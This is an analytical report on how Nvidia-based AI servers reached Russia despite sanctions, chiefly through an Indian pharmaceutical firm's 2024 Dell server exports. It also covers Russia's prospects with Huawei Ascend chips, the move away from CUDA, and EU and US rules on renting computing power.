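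The shipments declared under Nvidia's name probably contain more cards and modules than H100s, because most accelerators reach buyers inside another company's server, and the declaration would not name Nvidia. The average of about €330,000 per supplier is consistent with either one H100 server or 200 graphics cards, so it doesn't show which were shipped.

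## The India route

Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The company occupies the top three floors of an office building in northern Mumbai, according to Bloomberg Law's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024). Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) traced the servers for Bloomberg in *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, using records from the trade-data companies ImportGenius and NBD. The shipments were worth about $300 million and appear to be the largest well-documented delivery of AI accelerators to Russia since the invasion.

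### A drug distributor turns to servers

Shreya had sold medicines in Russia for decades. Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024) reports that the company was founded in Moscow in 1995. That may be when its Russian business began, because its Indian registration number contains the year 1991 and the code for Maharashtra, Mumbai's state. The number appears in Base's *SHREYA LIFE SCIENCES PRIVATE LIMITED*, an entry in a database of sanctioned companies.

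Shreya also owed money to a Russian bank, Promsvyazbank, which lent it $86 million in 2011–2013, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. The Indian technology site CIOL describes the bank as Shreya's main creditor and reports that it has repeatedly postponed the repayments. Promsvyazbank was privately owned when it made the loans. The Russian state took it over in late 2017, and it is now the state's bank for the defence industry. A creditor that keeps postponing repayments has influence over its debtor, and Shreya may well have welcomed a more profitable line of business. None of this shows that the bank ordered or paid for any servers.

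Shreya began exporting technology in September 2022. Its first shipment was computer hardware worth a little over $750,000 for Lanprint, a Russian trading company. It also supplied another Russian firm, Silkway. After the United States sanctioned both buyers, Shreya switched to two others, Main Chain and I.S LLC, which imported all of the Dell servers. Neither was under US sanctions when the servers arrived. Main Chain was founded in 2023 and advertises "turnkey import", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024). Companies that sell this service usually buy to order, so Main Chain probably had customers for the servers before they left Mumbai.

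Shreya sold about $22 million of medicines to Russia from January 2022 to August 2024, or less than $700,000 a month. Its new server business brought in about $60 million a month, almost ninety times as much.

### 7,984 accelerators

All the servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, which hold eight accelerators each. Lin and colleagues found specifications for 998 of them, and all 998 contained Nvidia H100s. That makes 7,984 H100s, with nearly five times the combined 16-bit speed of Russia's six large pre-war AI machines.

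The contents of the other 113 servers are less certain. Dell sold the model with either the H100 or AMD's competing MI300X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. These servers probably hold another 904 accelerators of one make or the other, which would bring the total to 8,888. The lower figure of 7,984, which excludes them, is safer to use.

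At $300 million for 1,111 servers, the average is about $270,000 per server, or $34,000 per accelerator including its share of the other hardware. TechSpot gives an average of $260,000 per server, which would make the total $289 million, a difference due only to rounding. Lawful buyers were paying roughly the same for such servers in 2024, so either Shreya took a modest margin or the declared values were lower than the real ones. The Russian importers would have added their own margin when reselling the servers, so the final users probably paid more.

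Bloomberg's count of Shreya's exports could be too high if the two databases recorded some shipments twice. Indian import data provide a partial check. They show that India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August 2024, more than enough to supply all the exports Bloomberg counted.

### Where the servers came from

The shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers list Malaysia as the country of origin. India imported 1,407 XE9680s from Malaysia in those months. If the 834 were among them, 59% of those imports went on to Russia. If all 1,111 were, the share was 79%.

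The country of origin on a customs form is where the product was made, and Dell has a factory in Malaysia. The documents are therefore what one would expect for an ordinary Dell server, and they are not evidence against any Malaysian trader. The Indian import records also show that the machines travelled from Malaysia to India, but the published findings do not identify the company that first bought them. Dell puts a serial number, which it calls a service tag, on every server, so it could probably find that buyer if it had the service tags of the machines in Russia.

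Malaysia's trade ministry and prime minister's office did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim met Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and praised the "enormous potential" for closer trade, including in advanced technology. The shipments in Bloomberg's data had ended by then, so the meeting cannot explain them.

Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped selling and supporting products in Russia in February 2022 and that it runs a strict trade compliance programme. Nvidia and AMD said that they work with partners to ensure that sales comply fully with export controls, and that they act on any violations. These statements are consistent with the customs records, because a manufacturer that refuses every Russian order can still sell to a distributor whose customer resells to a buyer in Moscow. They leave open whether anyone checked why so many of these machines were going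 to India in such a short time, and from there to a company that sells medicines.

Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's repeated requests for comment. Reporters visited its office twice and found nobody available to speak to them.

### The unknown users

The customs data trace the goods only as far as Main Chain and I.S, which are trading companies. Their customers could include banks, internet companies, cloud providers, research institutes or arms manufacturers, but the import records do not show which.

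The Euromaidan Press headline describes the servers as "used by military", which goes beyond the evidence. Such servers are on American and European control lists because they have possible military uses. That is a good reason to stop the trade, but it does not show where any particular machine went.

The eight H100s in a server can draw 5.6 kilowatts, so the accelerators in 998 servers need more than five megawatts, before counting CPUs and cooling. An organisation that bought hundreds of servers would need a proper data centre, and only a limited number of Russian companies have that much spare capacity. Smaller buyers could have taken a few servers each.

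A single cluster with all 7,984 accelerators would probably have ranked among the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2024, judging by the scores of other H100 machines. No such Russian machine appeared in that month's TOP500 ranking. Either the importers split the servers among several buyers, or the owner chose not to enter the ranking, since entry is voluntary and would have advertised a breach of American law. Bloomberg's count covers only servers. Training a large model on thousands of accelerators also requires fast network switches and cables, which someone would have had to import separately.

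### Lawful in India, prohibited by the United States

Under US export rules in 2024, Shreya could generally buy the servers without a licence, but it needed one to re-export them to Russia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would almost certainly have denied the application.

Indian law contains no equivalent ban. India has not joined the American and European sanctions, and its government does not regard business with Russia as illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *India Was a Hole... "Russia Imports 'NVIDIA AI Chips'*. Lin and colleagues describe Shreya's exports as perfectly legal. India does require a permit to export dual-use goods on its own control list, known as SCOMET. Servers as powerful as these might have needed one, even though India has not joined the sanctions.

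India has its own reasons for not joining the sanctions. It depends on Russia for much of its military equipment and has bought large quantities of discounted Russian oil since the invasion. It has called for an end to the fighting and for respect for territorial integrity, but has avoided openly condemning Russia. At the same time, it belongs to the Quad, a security group with the United States, Japan and Australia. From this position, India can treat a sale between an Indian company and a Russian one as its own affair, because it never agreed to the American policy behind the sanctions.

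The United States argues that a chip made with American technology remains subject to American conditions, even after several resales. American officials also say that Russia uses imported electronics to make weapons that kill Ukrainians, and that a neutral country's traders can do as much damage as an ally's. The Indian and American positions are legally compatible, because an exporter can comply with Indian law and still violate American law.

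The American government has the power to blacklist the exporter, which two commentaries overlooked. GZERO Media said it was unclear what recourse the United States had unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen, and CIOL expected Western governments to do no more than raise concerns with India.

### The Treasury's response and India's answer

The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published its investigation. They were among 275 people and organisations in 17 jurisdictions that it sanctioned that day. The Treasury almost certainly could not have prepared so many sanctions in three days, so it was probably already working on the case.

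These sanctions freeze any assets a company has under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks also risk penalties if they handle its Russian technology business. The Treasury said it sanctioned both companies because they operate in the technology sector of the Russian economy. It did not have to prove in court that a particular shipment had broken the export rules. This makes blacklisting much quicker than prosecution, but it also leaves the evidence largely untested.

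On the same day, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2024), confirmed in a notice that Americans could still trade with Shreya in medicines, its original business, and other humanitarian goods. Foreign companies would generally not risk sanctions for doing the same. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the permission also covers subsidiaries in which Shreya owns at least a 50% stake. A complete ban might have interrupted patients' supply of medicines.

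The Treasury confirmed that Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023, including advanced servers for AI, but it puts their total value at "tens of millions of dollars", less than Bloomberg does. Even $99 million would be only $89,000 for each of the 1,111 servers Bloomberg counted, about a third of the normal price for a machine with eight H100s. If Bloomberg's count is right, the Treasury's figure must leave out most of the servers or use values far below market prices. The department may have included only the shipments it could document from its own sources, since it needed to show what kind of business Shreya was in, not how large it was. Bloomberg's total is probably closer to the truth, because its server count is more specific and fits the Indian import data.

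India's foreign ministry responded on 2 November 2024 that, as it understood the matter, the sanctioned companies and transactions had not violated Indian law. It also pointed to India's membership of international export control groups and said officials were working to inform Indian companies of the rules that might affect them.

Shreya was still on the American sanctions list in April 2026, according to Base. Bloomberg's data end in August 2024, so they do not show whether the server shipments stopped before the sanctions or continued until October.

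### Other Indian suppliers

Shreya was one of fifteen Indian companies that the Treasury sanctioned on 30 October, and the State Department added four more. Most of the fifteen dealt in goods that have little to do with AI compute:

- KDG Engineering had sent more than 1,500 shipments of high-priority goods, including data transmission equipment and connectors.
- Emsystech had sent more than 800, including integrated circuits and tantalum capacitors.
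- Innovio Ventures had supplied at least $4.9 million of electronic equipment, including drones.
- Lokesh Machines had shipped machine tools and openly advertised its exports to Russia.
- Denvas Services, which several Russian nationals managed, had helped Russia obtain American microelectronics for weapons.

Shreya was the only one of the fifteen sanctioned Indian firms that the U.S. Treasury connected with AI servers. Most of the others sold small components or machine parts, so an estimate of Russia's compute based on the number of sanctioned firms could overstate the supply of accelerators.

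Hayers Infotech, another Indian company that supplied Main Chain, was not on either department's list that day. Shreya and Hayers together exported $434 million of advanced technology to Russia between February 2022 and Bloomberg's investigation, according to Asia Business Daily. Excluding the $300 million of Dell servers, the two companies sent $134 million of technology. That could include more accelerators, but converting the amount into H100s would require knowing the products.

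Bloomberg reported on 12 October 2024 that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. Officials put India's exports of such goods to Russia at more than $60 million in both April and May 2024 and $95 million in July. Shreya's server exports averaged $60 million a month over the same period. If the officials' totals include those servers, Shreya alone accounted for most of this trade.

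India's position in 2024 is a poor guide to its share in 2025 or 2026, because a ranking that depends so heavily on one exporter can change quickly. An Indian company can still act as an intermediary despite Malaysia's export permits and the American rule of November 2026, if it can find a supplier and is willing to risk being blacklisted.

### Bloomberg's $300 million and Yle's $108 million

Yle's total for all Nvidia products that reached Russia is only about a third of Bloomberg's total for one server model from one exporter.

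| | Bloomberg | Yle |
|---|---|---|
| Goods counted | Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers | Nvidia products |
| Period | April to August 2024 | From February 2022 |
| Suppliers | One | More than 300 |
| Value | About $300 million | More than €100 million (about $108 million) |

Both totals can be right only if Yle left out most of Shreya's servers. Yle's €100 million ($108 million) would buy 400 servers at $270,000 each, so even if its total covered nothing else, more than 700 of Shreya's would be missing. Yle's figure of "more than €100 million" is a minimum, but Yle would surely have given a higher one if it had found almost three times that amount from a single Indian company.

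The servers also seem to be missing from Yle's data, since neither nra.lv nor TechSpot names India among the suppliers' locations when describing Yle's findings. A $300 million shipment would have made India by far the largest source in the data, and journalists would have had little reason to leave it out.

The most likely reason for the gap is still that the importers declared the servers under Dell's name, but this is an inference. However, Bloomberg identified H100s in 998 of the machines, so at least some records described the chips inside. If the customs declarations that Yle used included those descriptions, a full-text search for "Nvidia" or "H100" should have found them. The explanation therefore holds only if Yle selected goods by manufacturer or if its records had less detailed descriptions.

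Yle may also have used different records. Bloomberg combined data from two commercial companies, and such collections often have gaps, so some of Main Chain's imports could be missing from Yle's records. Undervaluation is a less convincing explanation. For all of the servers to fit within Yle's total, the importers would have had to declare them at little more than a third of their price, and the total would still have no room for goods from the other 300 suppliers.

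If the two totals do not overlap, they add up to about $408 million of Nvidia products and servers built around accelerators. Some of that money paid for Dell's own parts, and up to 113 of the servers may contain AMD chips. The sum leaves out accelerators in servers from other manufacturers, such as Supermicro, unless importers declared them under Nvidia's name.

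## Chinese accelerators as a replacement

Nvidia servers can reach Russia only through intermediaries that break American law or don't ask where their goods are going. Chinese accelerators could in principle come straight from the maker, because China has not joined the sanctions. A Russian bank might then also get a warranty, spare parts and technical support. The chips are slower than Nvidia's but fast enough for much of what Russian companies do. Getting enough of them and training large models on them are bigger problems than their speed.

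### Speed, memory and interconnect

Huawei, a telecommunications company, leads the Chinese market for AI chips. Its main accelerator for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR early in the year and planned to ship the 950DT from the fourth quarter. In the table, the Ascend figures come from the research group Epoch AI, and most of the others are Nvidia's own ratings.

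| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers (petaflops) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (petaflops) | 2 | 2 | No 4-bit circuits | 13.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link to other accelerators, each way (terabytes per second) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

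Accelerators work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the comparison depends on the format. With 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a quarter as fast as the B300. With 4-bit numbers, it is about a seventh as fast as the B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which seems to contradict these figures. The likely reason is that the H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it peaks at two petaflops, a speed the Ascend reaches with 4-bit numbers. The favourable comparison therefore holds only for models that still work well at 4 bits, and training usually needs more bits than that.

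For a chatbot, memory bandwidth matters at least as much as arithmetic. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, and has to read its parameters from memory for each token. The 20-gigabyte model from the earlier example could produce at most 80 tokens per second for a single user on a 950PR, compared with about 170 on an H100, 200 on a 950DT and 400 on a B300. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, so a company that could get only this version would have a chip poorly suited to decode. The 950PR's memory may be even slower than this estimate assumes, since Tom's Hardware gives 1.4 terabytes per second for the Atlas 350, the card that carries it.

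Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the slower kind of memory found in phones, because Chinese factories could not make enough high-bandwidth memory. The previous model, the Ascend 910C, had twice the memory bandwidth but relied on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and processors from TSMC.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, now has to make most of the processors. Each processor contains two pieces of silicon, which Huawei has shrunk from about 665 to about 400 mm² each, probably to improve the yield. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², the formula applied earlier to an H100 at 65 nm gives a yield of 26% for the larger size and 45% for the smaller.

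Huawei is most competitive in connecting chips to each other. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 accelerators across 16 racks, and each can send 0.4 terabytes per second even when all the others are sending. Nvidia's comparable system connects only 72, at 0.9 terabytes per second each. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD is meant to connect up to 8,192 accelerators, but at that size they share some of the links, so two distant chips may communicate much more slowly than two neighbours. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this matters. A Russian company that bought Ascend cards from a dealer and put them in ordinary eight-card servers would get the weaker chips without the network that partly compensates for them.

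Russian companies have also tried chips from smaller Chinese makers, including MetaX of Shanghai, whose C500 card is roughly comparable to Nvidia's A100. MetaX is a minor supplier even in China, where it shipped about 66,000 accelerators in 2025. That was about 4% of the 1.65 million that Chinese vendors sold there, while Huawei shipped about half.

### Huawei's output and its customers

Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will also make 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. The total would be 1.5 million accelerators, nearly twice Huawei's 2025 output. On paper, they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year.

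Chinese internet companies want all of these chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR, nearly half of the $12 billion Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Alibaba and Tencent have placed large orders too. Demand is spreading beyond these three. Chinese executives surveyed planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30% (Fortune, 2026).

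Huawei cannot increase output quickly. SMIC's yields are weak, and a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished processor, so a batch that SMIC started in May 2026 would be ready around January 2027. Supply may stay tight after that because Chinese companies are using up their foreign high-bandwidth memory. They stockpiled more than ten million stacks before American controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Buyers are already paying more because of the scarcity. *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, an article on a Ukrainian site, describes an increase in September 2026.

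Russia's needs are small relative to Huawei's output. Matching the peak speed of the 7,984 H100s that arrived from India in 2024 would take about 16,000 Ascend 950s, roughly 1% of Huawei's output for 2026. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, the chips would cost about $320 million, excluding servers and networking. That is slightly more than the declared value of the whole Indian shipment.

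DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, reportedly received an allocation of the same size. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators and compared them to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Huawei could therefore equip a fairly large Russian cluster with little effect on its total sales, but it would have to give a sanctioned foreign bank as many accelerators as it reportedly gave DeepSeek. Neither Huawei nor any Russian company has announced such an allocation.

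### Sber's request

German Gref, Sber's chief executive, travelled to China in May 2026, when Vladimir Putin visited Beijing, to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips. He told Russian state television that he hoped the bank could use them for GigaChat, its family of language models, Reuters reported on 20 May. Gref did not say which chips he wanted. Tom's Hardware considers the Ascend 950 the most likely candidate and argues that Sber would need large numbers of both versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for training.

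Putin and Xi Jinping signed a joint declaration that day calling for closer cooperation in AI. Such a declaration does not give a buyer priority with Huawei, however, and six months later Sber still had no deal. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report from 26 November, quotes a person with knowledge of the discussions as saying they were inconclusive.

This claim comes from a single anonymous source, and "inconclusive" leaves open whether the Chinese side refused. The talks may be continuing, or Sber may have obtained a few chips for testing. A large purchase seems unlikely, though. The report appeared on the day that Putin attended Sber's annual AI conference, where the bank presented new versions of GigaChat. The conference would have been an obvious occasion to announce Chinese hardware.

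### Moving from CUDA to Huawei's software

Most AI developers write programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for common operations like multiplying two tables of numbers. On Nvidia hardware, CUDA supplies these routines and the compiler that turns new ones into instructions for the chip. Related Nvidia software moves data between accelerators. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind CUDA.

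How much work it takes to switch depends on what a company does with its accelerators. Running a popular open-weight model is easy, because Huawei or other developers have often adapted it already. The company installs Huawei's extension for PyTorch, loads the model and checks that the answers match those from an Nvidia machine. If its engineers have written their own CUDA routines to make a model faster, they have to rewrite them for a chip with a different internal layout and then tune them again. This tuning matters because the choice of inference software alone can change the speed of the same hardware more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI.

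Training a large model is much harder than running one. Thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks, and a fault in the communication software or a small numerical error can spoil the run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips later played some part in training DeepSeek's V4. As Tech Buzz China points out, "training" can mean the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or much lighter work such as fine-tuning, and Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

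Two weeks after Gref's interview, his first deputy at Sber, Alexander Vedyakhin, described CUDA as an industry standard that would be hard for any alternative chip to replace, according to Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. Sber has trained its models on Nvidia hardware for years, so it probably has a lot of code to move. It would also have less help with the switch than DeepSeek had, unless Huawei sent engineers to Moscow.

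Better software could narrow the gap. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because demanding customers kept finding its weaknesses. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to find the weaknesses in CANN, and a Russian buyer would benefit from the resulting improvements without paying for them.

### What Russian users report

The published Russian tests mostly cover inference, and their results are encouraging. T1, a large Russian IT group, tested more than 20 models on alternatives to Nvidia's chips in 2026. Коммерсантъ's *Т1 протестировал более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативных ускорителях Nvidia* (2026) reports that inference on Chinese chips cost 2 to 2.5 times less than on Nvidia's and gave answers of comparable quality.

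CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026), based on information from T1, is more cautious. It attributes the savings to matching the hardware to the task and says they are this large only in some cases. T1 also recommends a mixed fleet of Nvidia and Chinese accelerators to add capacity during a shortage, which would supplement Nvidia hardware rather than replace it.

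Comparable answer quality is to be expected, since the same model should give nearly the same answers on any chip that does the arithmetic correctly. Speed under heavy load and the number of failures would be more informative. Sanctions may also partly explain the cost comparison, because a Russian buyer pays every intermediary's margin on an Nvidia card. A Chinese chip can therefore be good value in Russia even if it would be a poor choice for a buyer in the United States.

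VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, has had a similar experience. In T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*, VTB's Vadim Kulik said that Chinese GPUs had worked reliably in tests and needed few modifications to fit the bank's systems. An engineer quoted in the same article, who knows how Russia's top supercomputers are assembled, agreed that a bank could run language models or video recognition on Chinese chips, but considered it significantly harder to create its own models on them. The two accounts are compatible because VTB wants digital assistants and AI agents, which it can build with existing models.

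Interest in Chinese accelerators has spread to Russia's regions. The development corporation of Yakutia, in north-eastern Siberia, has finished a pilot test of MetaX accelerators with T1's help, according to the Russian technology magazine Computerra. The corporation plans a data centre that will offer AI services to large companies in the region.

### The Russian market

Many companies would rather not assemble and adapt such hardware themselves. Russian vendors sell them packaged systems, known by the Russian abbreviation PAK, with servers, accelerators and software that the vendor has combined and tested together. The vendor, rather than the customer, then does most of the work of moving off CUDA. Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that PAKs with Chinese GPUs could reach the Russian market in 2027.

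At least one supplier is preparing for a switch to Chinese GPUs. Rubytech, which specialises in packaged systems, has completed tests of Russian language models on them, CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026) reported in August. Government bodies could be important customers if Russia adopts the proposal to allow foreign GPUs in state systems, which would cover Chinese GPUs as well as American ones.

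Companies in this market do not yet expect Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's on a large scale, according to Ведомости. Current sales support this view. The consultancy TAdviser, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, puts the Russian market for GPU-based AI accelerators at 62.7 billion roubles (about $750 million) in 2025, up by roughly a fifth in a year. Nvidia-based cards made up about 84% of the units sold. The most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that costs a few hundred dollars, so this share is a better guide to small offices and research groups than to large data centres. But it shows that many Russian developers still learn and work on CUDA.

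Price may push Russian buyers towards Chinese chips anyway. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, a Washington group that researches illicit trade, told Tom's Hardware that he saw no way for Russia to expand its computing capacity economically with Western chips alone. In his view, the defence industry can still afford them for individual weapons, but civilian technology companies cannot. The Indian shipments suggest that at least some buyers could pay $300 million within five months in 2024. Maggard's argument is stronger for the many smaller companies without such a budget, which are also the most likely customers for packaged systems.

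### Why Chinese suppliers may hold back

Chinese demand is enough to explain why Sber has had to wait. Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes to Chinese customers, who buy in larger quantities, pose no sanctions risk and help improve its software. The Chinese government also wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and each chip sold abroad makes this slightly harder.

Fear of American penalties is a second reason. The United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber in April 2022, and foreign companies and banks that do significant business with it risk sanctions themselves. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, the threat of such penalties made the Chinese foundries SMIC and Hua Hong unwilling to manufacture Elbrus and Baikal processors when the Russian government looked into moving production there. SMIC also makes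 the Ascend, and a company that sold finished Chinese chips to Russia would risk the same penalties.

Huawei has less to lose than most Chinese companies because the United States cut it off from most American technology years ago. But it still sells phones and network equipment in many countries and needs foreign banks to process the payments.

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could break American export rules. The bureau presumes that Huawei or its suppliers used American software or equipment to design or manufacture these chips, and did so without the American licence required under the foreign direct product rule. Anyone who knowingly buys, transports, finances or uses such a chip commits a further violation.

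The guidance predates the Ascend 950, but its reasoning applies to advanced Chinese chips in general. The 950 has a total processing performance of 8,000, well above the American threshold of 4,800.

The warning changes very little for Sber, which is already under sanctions. It is more likely to deter banks and freight companies that might handle a shipment, or a data centre in a third country that might host the chips. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped to enforce the American measures could be breaking Chinese law, so a Chinese supplier that wants to refuse a Russian order has good reason to cite its long waiting list rather than the American measures.

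Western governments do not always carry out such threats. In spring 2026, the European Union sanctioned the Chinese chipmaker Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic in its 20th package against Russia. About a month later, the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption because European carmakers had warned that they could run out of chips within weeks. Huawei's accelerators lack this protection because few European companies depend on them.

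### One dependence for another

The Russia Program, a research project on Russian politics and society, argues that Russia's search for technological independence has only changed which country it depends on. In a 2024 survey it cites, 30% of companies said that import substitution had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese software. Several Russian AI products are now built on Chinese open-weight models. If Russia comes to depend on Chinese hardware too, China would gain the power to cut off supply that the United States used in 2022, when American suppliers left Russia within months.

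China has less reason to use it, and an installed Ascend would keep running without Huawei's permission, as an A100 does without Nvidia's. Russia would feel the dependence more gradually, through prices, waiting times, software updates and access to the next generation of chips. Maggard expects the relationship to favour China, although he thinks Moscow would prefer a technology bloc in which the two are partners. In 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, raised the matter during a presidential visit and came away without a public commitment, which suggests that the relationship is still far from such a partnership.

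Buying Chinese accelerators would still leave Russia exposed to American controls. The Ascend 910C contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, and SMIC still relies on foreign machines to make the chips that replace the 910C. Any further restriction on Chinese chipmaking would reduce the number of accelerators available to Russia.

The change has barely begun in hardware, though. Most AI accelerators sold in Russia are still Nvidia's, and Russian companies that have spent years using CUDA have good reason to keep buying them. But China already has some control over this supply too, because most of the companies listed in Yle's customs records as sending Nvidia products to Russia are registered in China.

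## Computing power and models from abroad

A Russian company can avoid importing Chinese or American accelerators by renting ones that stay in another country, or by starting from a model that a foreign developer has already trained. Customs officers can do little to stop either, because only data crosses the border.

### Renting accelerators over a network

A company renting accelerators from a cloud provider copies its program and training text to the provider's data centre and starts the job remotely. The accelerators exchange parameter updates over fast links inside the data centre, so its distance from the company hardly matters. When training ends, the company downloads the parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and downloads in less than ten minutes over a gigabit-per-second line.

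Export controls were designed for goods, and a rented accelerator doesn't move or change owner. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised a cloud provider that supplying computing capacity was not in itself an export. Under that interpretation, a data centre that had lawfully imported H100s could rent them to customers it could not legally sell them to. Governments therefore needed separate rules for services.

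The EU was slow to ban cloud services to Russia. It considered a ban for its sixth sanctions package in 2022, and its press release announced one, but the final text left it out. Digital Watch's *Will the EU ban providing cloud services to Russia?* reports that a Council press officer said the announcement was an error.

The Council of the European Union imposed the ban more than three years later, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033* (2025). Since 25 November 2025, EU companies may not give the Russian government or companies established in Russia access to AI models or platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them. They also may not provide high-performance computing, including GPU access. National authorities can authorise exceptions, such as for Russian companies owned by EU or partner-country firms, or for Russians who contribute to international open-source projects.

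The European Commission has since explained these terms in answers to companies' questions. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update Revised Restrictions on the Provision of Services to Russia*, the computing ban covers GPU clusters and shared time on supercomputers. The AI ban applies whether customers use the model through a website or connect their own software to it. Baker McKenzie's *EU Issues New FAQ Guidance on Nord Stream Transaction Ban* notes that the guidance treats access to a hosted model separately from access to a training platform. A provider can therefore breach the ban even if it doesn't rent out identifiable GPUs.

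American law has no equally simple ban. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) bars Americans from providing IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. It also bars them from providing cloud services, but only for software used to manage businesses or to design and manufacture products. Renting out a bare GPU server fits neither category, although helping the customer design its training system might well count as consultancy.

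In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that providers of computing hardware might need a licence if they knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use it to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Its rule of 19 November 2026 goes further and restricts large rentals of hardware by companies from those countries, including Russia.

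| Rule | Services covered | Customers covered | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU services ban | Access to AI models and training platforms; GPU computing | Russian government; companies established in Russia | EU companies and citizens; business done in the EU |
| US Treasury services ban | IT consultancy and design; cloud services for certain business software | Anyone located in Russia | Americans; services from the United States |
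| US blocking sanctions | Nearly all services | Sber and other listed parties; companies they own at least half of | Americans; foreign firms risk penalties |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Large amounts of computing power | Companies from arms-embargoed countries | Data centres that use accelerators under American controls |

### What a provider has to check

Suppose a company registered in Almaty asks to rent 500 accelerators from a Kazakh data centre for three months. The company could be a local start-up or the subsidiary of a Russian bank, and the data centre can't tell which from the address. It needs to find out who ultimately owns the company and check the owners against sanctions lists. It also needs to know whether the company will resell the capacity, and roughly what the job is for.

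A cloud provider can easily establish some facts about a customer from company registers and bank details. The customer's purpose is harder to establish, because the provider normally sees how many accelerators a job uses and for how long, but doesn't read the program or data. A user's apparent location is also weak evidence, since ordinary privacy software can change it. Large rentals are the easiest to police, because few customers need hundreds of accelerators for months and a provider can investigate each one.

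The EU ban generally does not cover Kazakh providers, so the American rules matter most in Central Asia, where Nvidia supplies the main AI projects.

### Kazakhstan's plans and Russia's interest

Kazakhstan has close ties to Russia and reasonably good relations with the United States, and it is building data centres on a scale that could interest Russian companies. It already has a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200s and a stated speed of about 2 exaflops, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Turns from Pipelines to Processors* (2025). If that figure is for 8-bit calculations, the machine has roughly 500 to 1,000 accelerators.

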